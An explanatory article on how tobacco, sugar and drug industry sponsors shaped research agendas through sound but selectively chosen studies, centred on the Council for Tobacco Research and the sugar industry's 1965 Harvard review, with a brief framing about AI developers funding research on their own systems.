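# How tobacco, sugar and drug sponsors shaped research agendas through sound studies, and what this implies for AI research

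## What is agenda-shaping through sound studies?

Agenda-shaping means influencing a research field's conclusions by choosing what it studies, without interfering with the results. Researchers have documented it in the tobacco, food and drug industries, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where developers pay for much of the research on their own systems. In the United States, for example, five tobacco companies funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects examined topics such as whether carpet fumes were harmful and whether office plants improved the air, but few dealt with secondhand smoke.

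Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, described the centre at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). She said that none of its peer-reviewed projects focused on secondhand smoke, which is a little too strong. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* lists several of the centre's grants under that heading, including $389,805 to a Tulane University researcher in 1990 for a project on parents who stop smoking and their asthmatic children. But her broader point still holds, because other titles on the same list concern charcoal smoke, inhaled allergens, the genetics of asthma and viral infection.

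There is no need to suppose that the people who studied carpets got carpets wrong.

### A right answer and a full set of answers

People who use research to make a decision need to know whether each study is right and whether the studies together address the questions the decision depends on, which is called coverage here. A study is sound, as the term is used here, if its methods support its answer to the question it asks. Even when every study is sound, together they may leave out questions that matter to the decision.

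Suppose a city council is considering a ban on smoking in restaurants. It needs to know how much smoke the staff breathe, what the smoke does to them, whether better ventilation would remove enough of it, and how much a ban would reduce exposure. The council finds forty sound studies of indoor air, of which twenty are about carpets, fifteen about mould and five about ventilation. Together they address only one of its four questions, the one about ventilation, and forty more carpet studies would not change that. The council could easily conclude that bad indoor air comes mostly from furnishings, even though none of the studies contains a false statement.

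The problem there lies in the research agenda, which is the set of questions a field studies and the share of effort each one receives. A sponsor is an organisation that pays for research and has a stake in the findings. It can change those shares without pressuring anyone, by funding some questions and not others.

### What peer review checks

Before a journal publishes a paper, it usually sends the manuscript to other researchers in the field for criticism. PLOS ONE, a large general science journal, is unusually explicit about what these reviewers should judge. Under its *Guidelines for Reviewers*, they assess whether the paper is technically rigorous and meets scientific and ethical standards, but not how important it is, which many other journals also try to judge. Its guide for editors lists the checks on a research article: ethics, experiments and statistics of a high technical standard,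 a full and transparent account of the methods, conclusions that the data fully support, and clear writing. Editors must ignore novelty. This policy is sensible because it lets in replications and negative results that more selective journals may turn away, but it would also let in a competent study of office plants.

Even journals that consider a study's importance judge one manuscript at a time, so their referees have no way to object that other studies were never proposed. Grant reviewers are somewhat better placed because they see research before it happens, but they too choose among the proposals they receive.

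The checklists that reviewers use to assess medical evidence have the same blind spot. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews, covers 75 papers up to 2015 that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the pooled results, sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and reached favourable conclusions more often, with a ratio of 1.34. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. (The workshop proceedings mistakenly give "about 30 times more likely" instead of roughly 30% more likely.) The reviewers found no difference on standard measures of method, such as how researchers assigned patients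 to treatments and how many they lost track of. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment.

This tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor is called the funding effect. It is good evidence that the usual checks miss something, but weaker evidence of what they miss. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) gives three possible explanations that can apply even when methods meet high standards: how researchers frame the question, how they carry out the study, and whether they report it fully and accurately. Only the first is agenda-shaping. A less sinister possibility is that companies tend to pay for trials of products that already look promising. The funding effect therefore can't measure agenda-shaping, but it does show that a literature can be skewed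 even when the methods of its studies are judged sound.

### Where a sponsor can choose

The broadest choice a sponsor makes is the topic. Of the food-industry projects that Alice Fabbri and colleagues examined, 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% the consumption of highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only two funders, Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science, had disclosed enough for the researchers to analyse, as the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) acknowledges. Because the figures cover only what those two funded, and not what others stopped studying, they can't establish Bero and Grundy's broader claim that Coca-Cola's money reshaped a whole field around exercise, to the exclusion of nutrition.

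Within a topic, the sponsor can pick the hypothesis. Researchers funded by the gambling industry tend to look for psychological or genetic traits that make some people prone to addiction, and Bero told the National Academies workshop that tobacco companies had done much the same with nicotine addiction. Such traits may well exist, but a study of them in gamblers won't show whether the design of slot machines contributes to addiction, because it doesn't vary the design.

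Sponsors can also influence a study's method, including what it measures, in whom, at what dose and for how long. Food companies have favoured studies of single nutrients over studies of whole diets. A manufacturer can add a nutrient to a product, but it has no whole diet to sell. Medical researchers may use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as heart rhythm, in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Choices of method can also make a study unsound. In 2018, the US National Institutes of Health stopped a worldwide trial of moderate drinking and heart health that alcohol companies had agreed to fund. In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) used e-mails among officials, researchers and companies to reconstruct the industry's part in the trial, and they describe its design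 as biased.

The choice of comparator affects what a trial can show. The comparator is whatever the drug is tested against: another treatment, another dose, or a placebo with no active ingredient. A 2006 overview cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A trial against placebo can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a drug works better than a placebo, but it doesn't show whether the drug works better than those doctors can already prescribe, which is what a patient with several effective options needs to know.

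A sponsor can also choose to fund researchers whose honest, settled methods already tend to produce answers it likes, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. Sponsors can use other criteria too. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that when the tobacco company Philip Morris set up a programme of research grants, one test for an application was whether funding it would enhance the company's credibility.

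Finally, once the results are in, the sponsor chooses which ones to publicise. The finding can be accurate and the study independent; the sponsor spends its money on reprints, conferences and press coverage. If the publicised work concerns other causes of a harm that the sponsor's product also causes, the practice is called industrial distraction. Bero and Grundy compare sponsorship to a megaphone, which seems right for this stage because publicity changes which studies people hear about, and so which questions seem to be under debate.

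How much of this a sponsor controls depends on the arrangement, which can range from a grant to a university scientist who then works alone to an ordinary drug trial. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, estimates that 70 to 75% of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials to order. He considers "funding" a misleading word for this, since the company and its contractors design the trial, analyse it and usually draft the paper. He thinks the usual talk of conflicted researchers misses this. He allows that a company running its own trial could be said to have a conflict of interest, but finds it more natural to say that the company is acting in its own interests.

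### Fraud and concealment

None of the six choices requires falsifying data or hiding results, though sponsors have done both. In one case of outright misconduct that Sismondo describes, documents from a lawsuit against Forest Laboratories showed that company employees had managed the publication of a trial of the antidepressant citalopram so that its conclusions on efficacy and safety were inconsistent with the data. Concealment is more common. Bero reported at the National Academies workshop that seven of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin were never published. When Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats produced unfavorable results, the company ordered the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish.

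Altering data and hiding trials differ from agenda-shaping in how they can be detected. A second team that repeats an experiment or reanalyses its numbers has a fair chance of noticing altered data, and a public register or a court order may reveal a trial that a company has hidden. But the carpet studies would all hold up if repeated, and a search of the company's files might find no missing study, because nobody ever ran it. Poor coverage can be fixed only by doing the absent research, which requires somebody to notice the gap and pay for the work.

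In practice, sponsors combine the three. Legg and colleagues sorted 68 publications on corporate influence into 19 strategies used across eight industries, from alcohol and gambling to fossil fuels and tobacco. The first strategy is to fund "safe" research, which may be methodologically sound but suits the sponsor because of its focus. They found this strategy in all eight industries, along with efforts to control the reporting of unfavourable results or suppress their publication. Besides peer-reviewed work, the Center for Indoor Air Research paid for projects that did concern secondhand smoke, never went through peer review, and were used as evidence in court cases.

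Some cases are borderline. A placebo trial is a sound way to test whether a drug has any effect. If the researchers then recommend the drug over its rivals, their conclusion goes beyond their data, and the fault is in the write-up. Cochrane found some sign of this, since results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others (a risk ratio of 0.83). So part of the funding effect probably comes from overstatement, which an attentive referee could in principle catch.

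### How common is it?

The broadest attempt to find out is a 2018 scoping review, a survey of what kinds of evidence exist on a question, by Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney. They searched three large databases of scientific literature from their beginnings to September 2017, checked reference lists, and asked experts for anything they had missed. They accepted any field and any study design but excluded papers that dealt only with a sponsor's influence on methods, results or conclusions, which left 36 articles. That exclusion makes the review useful here because it separates the choice of question from the later stages of research.

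Nineteen of them compared research topics by funding source and found that industry favoured work that could lead to something a company can sell, such as drugs and devices in medicine or single nutrients in food. Because these comparisons don't track changes over time, they cannot show whether funding drew researchers to a topic or went to researchers already working on it. They also depend on authors disclosing their funding. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017), which looked at cohort studies (studies that follow groups of people over time), reports no significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other research, but notes that few of the studies disclosed food-industry money. Sponsorship may have no effect on the topics of cohort studies, or many sponsored papers may have been misclassified as not industry-funded.

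Ten articles asked researchers themselves about industry's influence. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should have a say in the agenda, and their views tended to differ by whether they accepted industry money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that interviews can miss influences on researchers' choice of topic because researchers may not notice them. It also cites earlier studies that found no significant skew in academic agendas. The literature on alcohol is weaker still. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* collects statements from researchers that the industry funds only certain kinds of question, but cautions that these are views and not measurements.

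Even if all nineteen comparisons hold, they do not show harm, because they only count topics by sponsor. Companies naturally study their own products, and if their money adds to public funding, the independent studies still exist and coverage is no worse than before. Sponsorship does harm only if the money draws researchers away from other questions or the sponsored studies crowd the others out of view. The interviews offer some support for the first effect. Evidence for the second has to come from particular fields.

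The remaining seven articles in the review come closest to doing that, because they draw on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These documents show that sponsors wanted research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them in court, and that they planned to spread these agendas through conferences and committees that included people from outside the industry. They don't prove that the plans worked. Such documents are also available only where someone has forced their release, which may partly explain why Legg and colleagues could document all 19 of their strategies for tobacco but only ten for gambling. The tobacco archive is by far the fullest. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* puts it at millions of pages and says that outsiders can see how the industry's research worked only because of those pages.

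## What did the tobacco industry's research council fund, and what did it leave out?

Litigation brought to light more than 1.6 million pages from the Council for Tobacco Research, which American cigarette makers used to pay outside scientists from 1954 to 1999. Other scientists reviewed the council's ordinary grants, and much of that work was good biology. The council also handled money for projects that the companies' lawyers picked, and those need to be judged separately.

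The fullest insider's account comes from Harmon McAllister, a biochemist who joined the council in 1983 and became its last scientific director. The companies submitted his written testimony, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*, to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in their defence against a federal racketeering suit. He had worked for the council for 21 years and was still its consultant, so his opinions should be treated with some caution. His figures are more reliable because they come from annual reports and minutes that the government's lawyers could check.

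### The founding promise

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. *Reader's Digest* then brought the news to a mass audience in "Cancer by the Carton". The heads of the biggest tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, because their money could amplify the researchers who doubted the link. According to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry in a wiki hostile to the industry, the companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 to draft a public statement.

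On 4 January 1954 hundreds of newspapers carried an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which tobacco companies promised to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and tell the public what it found. They also announced a new body to do this, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose members were seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses and growers' associations. Later that month the committee told the Justice Department that it would aid research into tobacco and health, particularly into the "alleged relationship" between tobacco and lung cancer. Because the sponsors chose this aim themselves, it is a fair standard for judging what the committee's research covered.

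The committee hired Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director, a post he held until his death in 1971. Little was a well-known cancer researcher who had developed inbred strains of laboratory mice and was among the first scientists to identify genetics as a possible factor in cancer. He would have been interested in heredity whoever paid him, so his appointment looks like industrial selection, though the appointment alone doesn't show why the companies wanted him. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that his associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation.

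In January 1964 the committee dropped "Industry" from its name and became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 researchers at some 300 institutions by the time it stopped paying scientists in 1999. McAllister puts its total spending at about $317 million, not adjusted for inflation, and counts at least 6,400 publications, most of them in peer-reviewed journals. None of these totals includes the special projects.

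### How an ordinary grant worked

The council, which had no laboratory of its own, gave grants to scientists at universities, hospitals and other non-profit institutions, who proposed the work themselves. Under the procedure McAllister ran in the 1990s, applicants first sent in a short outline, which three members of the council's Scientific Advisory Board rated. Those rated well enough then submitted a full application. Two board members wrote detailed reviews of each application, sometimes with help from an outside expert, and the whole board met in New York for two or three days to discuss the proposals and score them from 1 to 5 by secret ballot.

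The council's staff averaged the scores and ranked the applications. The scientific director funded the highest-ranked ones, with occasional exceptions to balance fields such as heart and lung research. Most projects ran for three years.

None of the board's members had worked for a tobacco company. McAllister compares the procedure to that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The two look very similar on paper, but a lot happened before anyone voted.

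The council invited research on the "disease processes" associated with smoking, including cancer, emphysema, heart disease and stroke. Almost any study of how cells divide or how arteries harden fits that description. McAllister did not ask applicants to use tobacco or smoke in their experiments, because he thought a study could be relevant without them. From about 1971, a committee of the board also read early proposals and encouraged or discouraged the scientists who sent them, so a discouraged scientist could give up before the proposal was scored.

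The council explicitly refused to fund research on how to design cigarettes, or on whether some brands did more harm than others. McAllister understood that this came from antitrust law, which limits what competing companies may do together. That may well be the true reason, but whatever the motive, the industry's main research body would not help smokers find out which cigarettes were most dangerous.

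Lawyers also had some part in this channel. In 1978 the council's directors, who represented the cigarette companies, authorised its legal counsel to make sure projects fell within the council's legally permissible activities. Counsel reviewed some grant applications for several years afterwards. McAllister understood that these lawyers also represented one or more of the companies.

### The projects that lawyers chose

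The special projects ran from 1966 to 1990. According to *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, part of the U.S. Department of Justice's case against the companies, lawyers recommended which projects to approve and the companies accepted the recommendations. Lawyers then administered the work and reported on it to a Committee of Counsel. The process described there had no equivalent of the board's secret ballot.

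Lisa Bero and colleagues had reached a similar view some years before the suit, from confidential documents of Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco. The documents came from an anonymous source, Congress and a former company officer. In *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), they conclude that lawyers helped to select outside research, that scientific merit played little role, and that the industry had described its review process to the public quite differently. The industry used the results to gain good publicity, to draw attention away from the health dangers of tobacco, and to influence policymakers, sometimes covertly.

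The finding about merit probably holds for the lawyers' projects but not for everything the industry paid for. Several scientists who have Nobel Prizes received ordinary grants, which would be surprising if the selection process ignored merit.

At least one serious scientist sought research money through the council's lawyers. Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, wrote to one of them in November 1965, asking to work on data indicating that the clinical effects of cancer were no worse in smokers than in non-smokers. The government later cited his letter in the racketeering case. Yet according to McAllister's testimony, Feinstein also held an ordinary grant and won the Gairdner award, one of the highest honours in medical research. His question was a reasonable one for a doctor with cancer patients, but even an accurate answer would not show how much more often smokers get cancer,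 which was what the companies had promised to look into.

### What the grants paid for

Much of the money went into basic biology. Stanley Cohen of Vanderbilt University studied the proteins that tell cells to grow, and Harold Varmus of the University of California studied oncogenes, which can help turn a healthy cell cancerous. Avram Hershko and Aaron Ciechanover, in Israel, worked out how cells tag unwanted proteins for destruction. Ferid Murad, who held grants from 1978 to 1989, studied nitric oxide's role in signalling in the heart and blood vessels.

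The council was also interested in why some people were more prone to disease than others. It held a conference on "constitutional factors" in disease in 1966, and later paid for work on an enzyme, aryl hydrocarbon hydroxylase, that researchers hoped would predict who was susceptible to cancer. It also supported many studies of how nicotine acts on the brain. Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley (2019), in *Mechanisms of influence*, note that the industry's various research bodies liked to fund work on air pollution and "sick buildings", which kept other possible causes of illness in the public eye.

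In his testimony, McAllister described several projects he was proud of, including Hershko's and Murad's. When the lawyer asked whether any of them had used tobacco or tobacco smoke in the laboratory, he said no. He thought the most informative experiments by the mid-1980s explored the disease process itself, so that scientists could then understand how the known constituents of smoke affected it.

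That is a defensible view about how to learn the mechanism of cancer. But someone deciding whether to smoke, or whether to tax cigarettes, mainly needs to know whether smoking causes disease and how often. Epidemiologists answer that by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. They had largely done so by 1964, when the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report on smoking. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the judgment that ended the racketeering trial, Kessler (2006) treats that report as a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease. After 1964 the council's biologists could still add a great deal about how smoking causes disease, but their grants did little to answer whether it does, which the companies kept describing in public as an open question.

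Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, described the industry's strategy in a 1972 memorandum that SourceWatch reproduces from the court's opinion. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the strategy had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", and he listed encouraging objective research as part of the same strategy. The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* reports that an unnamed Philip Morris executive called the council an industry "shield". Funding real research would make the council more effective in that role.

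### What it avoided

The council did once commission research directly on smoke. Besides awarding grants, it signed about 30 contracts, worth $15 million in total, for work it specified itself instead of waiting for applications. About $12 million of this went to one laboratory, Microbiological Associates, to expose mice to cigarette smoke between about 1970 and 1981. The aim was to find a strain of animal that developed the kind of lung cancer associated with smoking in people, so that researchers could study how smoke causes it.

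Some of the later experiments tested whether smoke added to the effect of other carcinogens. The researchers injected known carcinogens into the windpipes of cancer-prone mice and then exposed them to whole smoke. According to McAllister, the doses needed to produce any tumours were so high that nobody could draw a conclusion about the smoke. The board let the work lapse, and the council published the laboratory's final report in 1984.

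Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, criticized these contracts in 1977, complaining that contract research "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". He had a point, since a sponsor who writes the question has more control than one who waits for scientists to propose their own. But scientists may not propose the question that matters. An NIH official, Dr Endicott, said in 1968 that his agency received few proposals on smoking that were "right on target", and that contracts had proved its best way of getting specific answers. So some of the council's drift into general biology would probably have happened under an honest sponsor too. The NIH, however, used contracts to fill the gap, while the council spent less than 5% of its money on them.

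In March 1980 a Philip Morris scientist, Dr Seligman, sent a colleague at Lorillard a list of "subjects to be avoided". The list included new tests for whether a substance causes cancer, attempts to relate human disease to smoking, and experiments that need large doses of a carcinogen to show an additional effect of smoking.

McAllister found no sign that the council received this letter. He gave examples of projects the council supported on the first two subjects after 1980, and of work on the third that continued into 1981. One grantee, for instance, found an association between smoking in women and anti-estrogenic effects. His examples refute any claim that the list was a binding rule, but they don't show what share of the grants went to such work, which is what matters for the research agenda.

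The council's handling of the susceptibility enzyme is harder to interpret. In January 1978 Dr Osdene, a Philip Morris scientist, recommended in a memorandum that the council stop its human studies of the enzyme. In March the council sponsored a conference on the subject, which the chairman of its scientific board called the worst scientific meeting he had ever attended. In April the board decided that the enzyme merited only minimal further funding. Perhaps the board was right that this was a bad line of research, and some funding continued for several years. The company and the scientists had different reasons for wanting less of this work, and we can't tell from the grant list whose reasons prevailed.

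Some tobacco executives also complained that the council's research was irrelevant. McAllister names Addison Yeaman of Brown & Williamson as the most persistent critic among the managers and Dr Wakeham of Philip Morris as the most persistent among the scientists. He thinks they judged projects superficially, by their titles, and notes that Yeaman later called himself "a very glib critic". The complaints are evidence against the idea that the companies dictated every grant, since people who control a programme rarely need to complain about it. They also show that some insiders saw the same gap in coverage as outside critics.

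### Hans Selye and stress

The career of the endocrinologist Hans Selye (1907–1982) shows both kinds of influence. Selye, who was highly respected, made stress a medical idea, largely through experiments on rats. In *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"*, Petticrew and Lee (2011) used the industry's internal documents to show that he received extensive tobacco funding and that the industry used his research in court to argue that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer.

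Selye developed the concept of stress himself, and the tobacco industry saw that it could be useful. Microwave News' *Hans Selye* reports that William Shinn, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argued in a 1966 memo that Selye could help the industry. Up to this point, the case is ordinary agenda-shaping.

Mark Petticrew said in a public radio report carried by WRVO (2014) that the lawyers also vetted the content of Selye's papers, agreed the wording and suggested topics for him to comment on. This was corrupt, because someone who reads a paper under Selye's name expects his judgement and can't allow for the influence of a law firm that the paper doesn't mention.

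The industry's argument from his work also had a flaw that better rat experiments would not have fixed. Even sound proof that stress causes heart disease would not show that smoking is harmless, because a disease can have several causes. To test whether stress explains the harm attributed to smoking, a researcher would have to measure stress and smoking in the same people, then compare smokers with non-smokers under equal stress. If stress were the real cause, the two groups would have similar rates of heart disease.

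The companies also used stress to sell cigarettes, promoting smoking as a scientifically approved "diversion" that could help people avoid stress and the diseases it brings, according to The Rheumatologist. They paid for research on "Type A" behaviour, the driven, stress-sensitive personality that became a popular explanation for illness. Petticrew told the same radio programme, as carried by KPBS (2014), that the industry was a major funder and stimulant of stress research. The documents are good evidence of the funding and of what the lawyers hoped to get from it. It is much harder to establish how much smaller the field would have been without tobacco money, because many people with no ties to the industry were also interested in stress.

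### A council for smokeless tobacco

Makers of snuff and chewing tobacco also had a research council, but they faced fewer lawsuits than the cigarette companies did. If fear of lawsuits is what distorted cigarette research, the smokeless industry might have been freer to let scientists choose their own questions.

Timberlake, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Did the United States smokeless tobacco industry use cigarette industry strategies*, gathered 177 internal documents from the 1970s to the 1990s and sorted the summaries of 189 projects that the Smokeless Tobacco Research Council supported between 1982 and 1997. Of these projects, 78 concerned nicotine, including its possible use as a treatment for conditions such as Tourette's syndrome. Only three, fewer than 2%, used epidemiology, the method best suited to finding out whether users of the product get more disease.

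The documents also show that lawyers guided the research programme. The industry argued against research on carcinogens specific to tobacco, attacked a study comparing people who had mouth and throat cancers with people who did not, and relied on its grantees to testify against restrictions.

But 30 of the projects dealt with extracts or constituents of smokeless tobacco, including N-nitrosonornicotine, one of the carcinogens whose study the industry opposed. Results from these projects could have harmed the sponsor. Timberlake and colleagues therefore conclude only that the balance of projects likely favoured the industry and that scientific discovery can't have been the only purpose. Even this depends on how much epidemiology one thinks a balanced programme would contain. It also rests on a count of projects rather than dollars, and a single large population study can cost as much as many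 laboratory grants. Still, three out of 189 is so few that the programme would look balanced only with a very generous allowance for cost.

### The case for the science

The council's defenders can point out that seven of its grantees have won Nobel Prizes and that federal health officials cited research it funded. The Surgeon General's 1964 report cited 38 publications from research that the council's predecessor had supported, and relied on a survey of the world literature on tobacco that the predecessor had helped pay for. Later Surgeon General's reports, up to 1994, cited council-funded work about 450 times. When the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, despite the companies' opposition, it cited 114 council-funded publications to support its claim.

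Some of the findings were bad for the sponsor. Eric Tang of the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, funded by a council grant from 1995 to 1998, helped show how benzo[a]pyrene, a constituent of cigarette smoke, disables p53, a gene that protects the body against tumours. McAllister describes this as part of the evidence for a precise mechanism by which smoking causes lung cancer. Another grantee, John Minna, found in 1994 that nicotine could block the self-destruction of lung cancer cells, one of the body's main defences against the disease.

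The Nobel Prizes are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. McAllister says that all seven winners "went on to" receive the prize after council funding, but his own dates show Cohen's funding starting in 1987, the year after his prize. Louis Ignarro's started in 1997, one year before his. More than half of the 6,400 papers also acknowledge a government agency or a public health organisation, so the council often shared the credit. McAllister does not say how many references the Surgeon General's reports contain altogether, so his figures don't show what share the 450 citations make up.

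Even with those deductions, the council clearly paid for a lot of sound and useful science. But even a Nobel-worthy discovery about how cells dispose of proteins would not have taught a smoker in 1975 anything about cigarettes.

Scientists also didn't have to doubt the dangers of smoking to take part. Australia's three big tobacco companies ran a similar body, the Australian Tobacco Research Foundation. Freeman and colleagues recount that in 1988 the foundation's entire scientific advisory committee wrote to the *Medical Journal of Australia* to declare that they unanimously agreed smoking caused disease. They had believed this while helping the foundation, and the arrangement had suited the companies for nearly twenty years. After the scientists stated their view publicly, the foundation declined, and it closed in 1994.

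### The 2006 judgment

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999, and on 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found them liable under the federal racketeering law. She held that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged, and that they had falsely denied and minimised the harm of smoking for decades. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability and almost all of her remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

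Lawyers figure heavily in her opinion. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her as writing that "they directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". She also found that they vetted research papers, used grants to subsidise "friendly" scientific witnesses, paid those witnesses enormous fees and often hid the witnesses' links to the industry. This goes well beyond agenda-shaping, because a witness who hides who pays him deceives the court even if his studies are accurate.

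Kessler, however, deals with the council's own research activities separately from the special projects, which she covers under a heading about joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. This division is sensible, and it means the judgment is not a verdict on the 1,335 grants. A grant was honest research if independent scientists had ranked it by secret ballot and its holder was free to publish, even if the companies hoped to gain from it. Where lawyers chose a study for its value in court, settled the wording of a paper, or hid the industry connection, the dealing was dishonest, even if the measurements hold up. The companies also used the honest grants in their fraud, citing them as proof that they were seeking the truth about smoking while acknowledging in internal documents the link between smoking and disease that they denied in public.

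The court's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* expressly does not apply to the council, which had dissolved in November 1998 under settlements with the states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains that the judgment did bar the companies from rebuilding the council or its sister organisations in form or function. By then Philip Morris had already started its own grant programme. Freeman and colleagues cite a critical analysis of the first round of projects, which found that the programme favoured work likely to support the company's aims.

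## Did the sugar industry change what was studied about heart disease?

The sugar industry tried to influence research on diet and heart disease, but nobody has shown that its money changed the course of that research. In the 1960s it secretly paid for a review article that blamed fat, and in 1970 it stopped funding a rat study whose early results looked bad for sugar. Its effect on tooth decay research is much better documented. A US government agency took much of the text for a call for research proposals from an industry report.

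Most of the evidence comes from Cristin Kearns of the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues. In 2010 she searched the web and found the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the industry's Sugar Research Foundation until he died in 1971. The papers included 319 relevant documents (1,551 pages), about a thousandth of what litigation released from the Council for Tobacco Research.

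The foundation dates from 1943. According to *Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines*, it funded research "to protect the existing markets for sugar and to produce new ones". Its first scientific director reported that prevailing opinion blamed sugar for tooth decay, obesity and diabetes, but he thought only tooth decay mattered. Warnings about heart disease followed in the 1950s.

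### Project 226

In the 1950s, nutritionists were looking for what in the diet had caused a steep rise in deaths from heart disease. The American Ancel Keys blamed fat, and the British nutritionist John Yudkin came to blame sugar. *From John Yudkin to Jamie Oliver* (2018), a chapter on the history of the dispute, recounts that Yudkin found that consumption of fat and of sugar in 34 countries matched almost exactly. Because comparing such countries can't show which of the two does the damage, researchers also fed people or animals different diets and measured the fats in their blood.

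Sugar's apparent effect depended on which blood fat researchers measured. Hegsted's group at Harvard found that sugar had little effect on cholesterol, but other scientists suspected that it raised triglycerides, another blood fat. Greger points out in *Sugar Industry Attempts to Manipulate the Science* that researchers recognised triglycerides as a separate risk factor only about five years after the Harvard review appeared.

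The foundation commissioned that review, Project 226, in 1965 as its first project on heart disease. Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, the chair of Harvard's nutrition department, wrote it. The Verge's *Inside the fight over the sugar conspiracy* gives the payment as $6,500, or about $49,000 in 2018 money.

*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) uses internal documents to reconstruct how the Sugar Research Foundation shaped a review it paid for. The foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles for inclusion, and received drafts. The review, published in two parts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of coronary heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. It did not disclose the foundation's funding or role.

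The Verge reports that the foundation "cherry-picked" the papers for review, but Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz say in their abstract only that it contributed articles, not that it chose them all. Receiving a draft gave the foundation a chance to object, but it doesn't prove that the review's authors changed anything as a result.

The review included some of the evidence against sugar. It described experiments in which rats that ate starch had lower cholesterol than rats that ate sucrose (table sugar). But it concluded that animal experiments had little value for judging sugar's risk to the heart. Kearns and her colleagues accuse the reviewers of a double standard in how they criticised the studies that implicated sugar, whether these were population surveys, experiments or work on mechanisms. If they are right, the review was not a sound study, and Project 226 was worse than agenda-shaping.

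### The historians' objection

In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), the public health historians Johns and Oppenheimer say they think this story stretches the comparison with tobacco too far and applies later standards to the scientists. They do not defend the sugar industry or claim that it had no influence. Their main argument is about the order of events, as described in *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a CUNY SPH press release about their article. By the mid-1960s, Hegsted's group had just completed a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat from foods such as butter raised people's cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The findings dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry then heard about them and paid the same scientists to review the literature and elaborate their theory.

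The Harvard group held its view before the sugar money arrived, and that view went against the interests of an earlier sponsor. But the gap between the group's reaching this view and receiving sugar money was fairly short. Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory* puts Hegsted's 1965 paper on fat and cholesterol two years before his sugar funding, but the Sugar Research Foundation commissioned the review in 1965.

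Hegsted was also an unlikely ally of the sugar industry. He was the main editor of the 1977 *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which advised Americans to cut their sugar intake by 40% because of tooth decay and possibly diabetes. He later lost his government post after his advice on fat angered the beef industry.

His view of fat was mainstream. The American Heart Association had already told Americans to limit saturated fat, and the government embraced the same idea. It drew on feeding studies and large population studies such as the one at Framingham, Massachusetts. The case against sugar had far less data and far fewer expert supporters. Most heart researchers would probably still have worked on fat if the foundation had never paid for a review.

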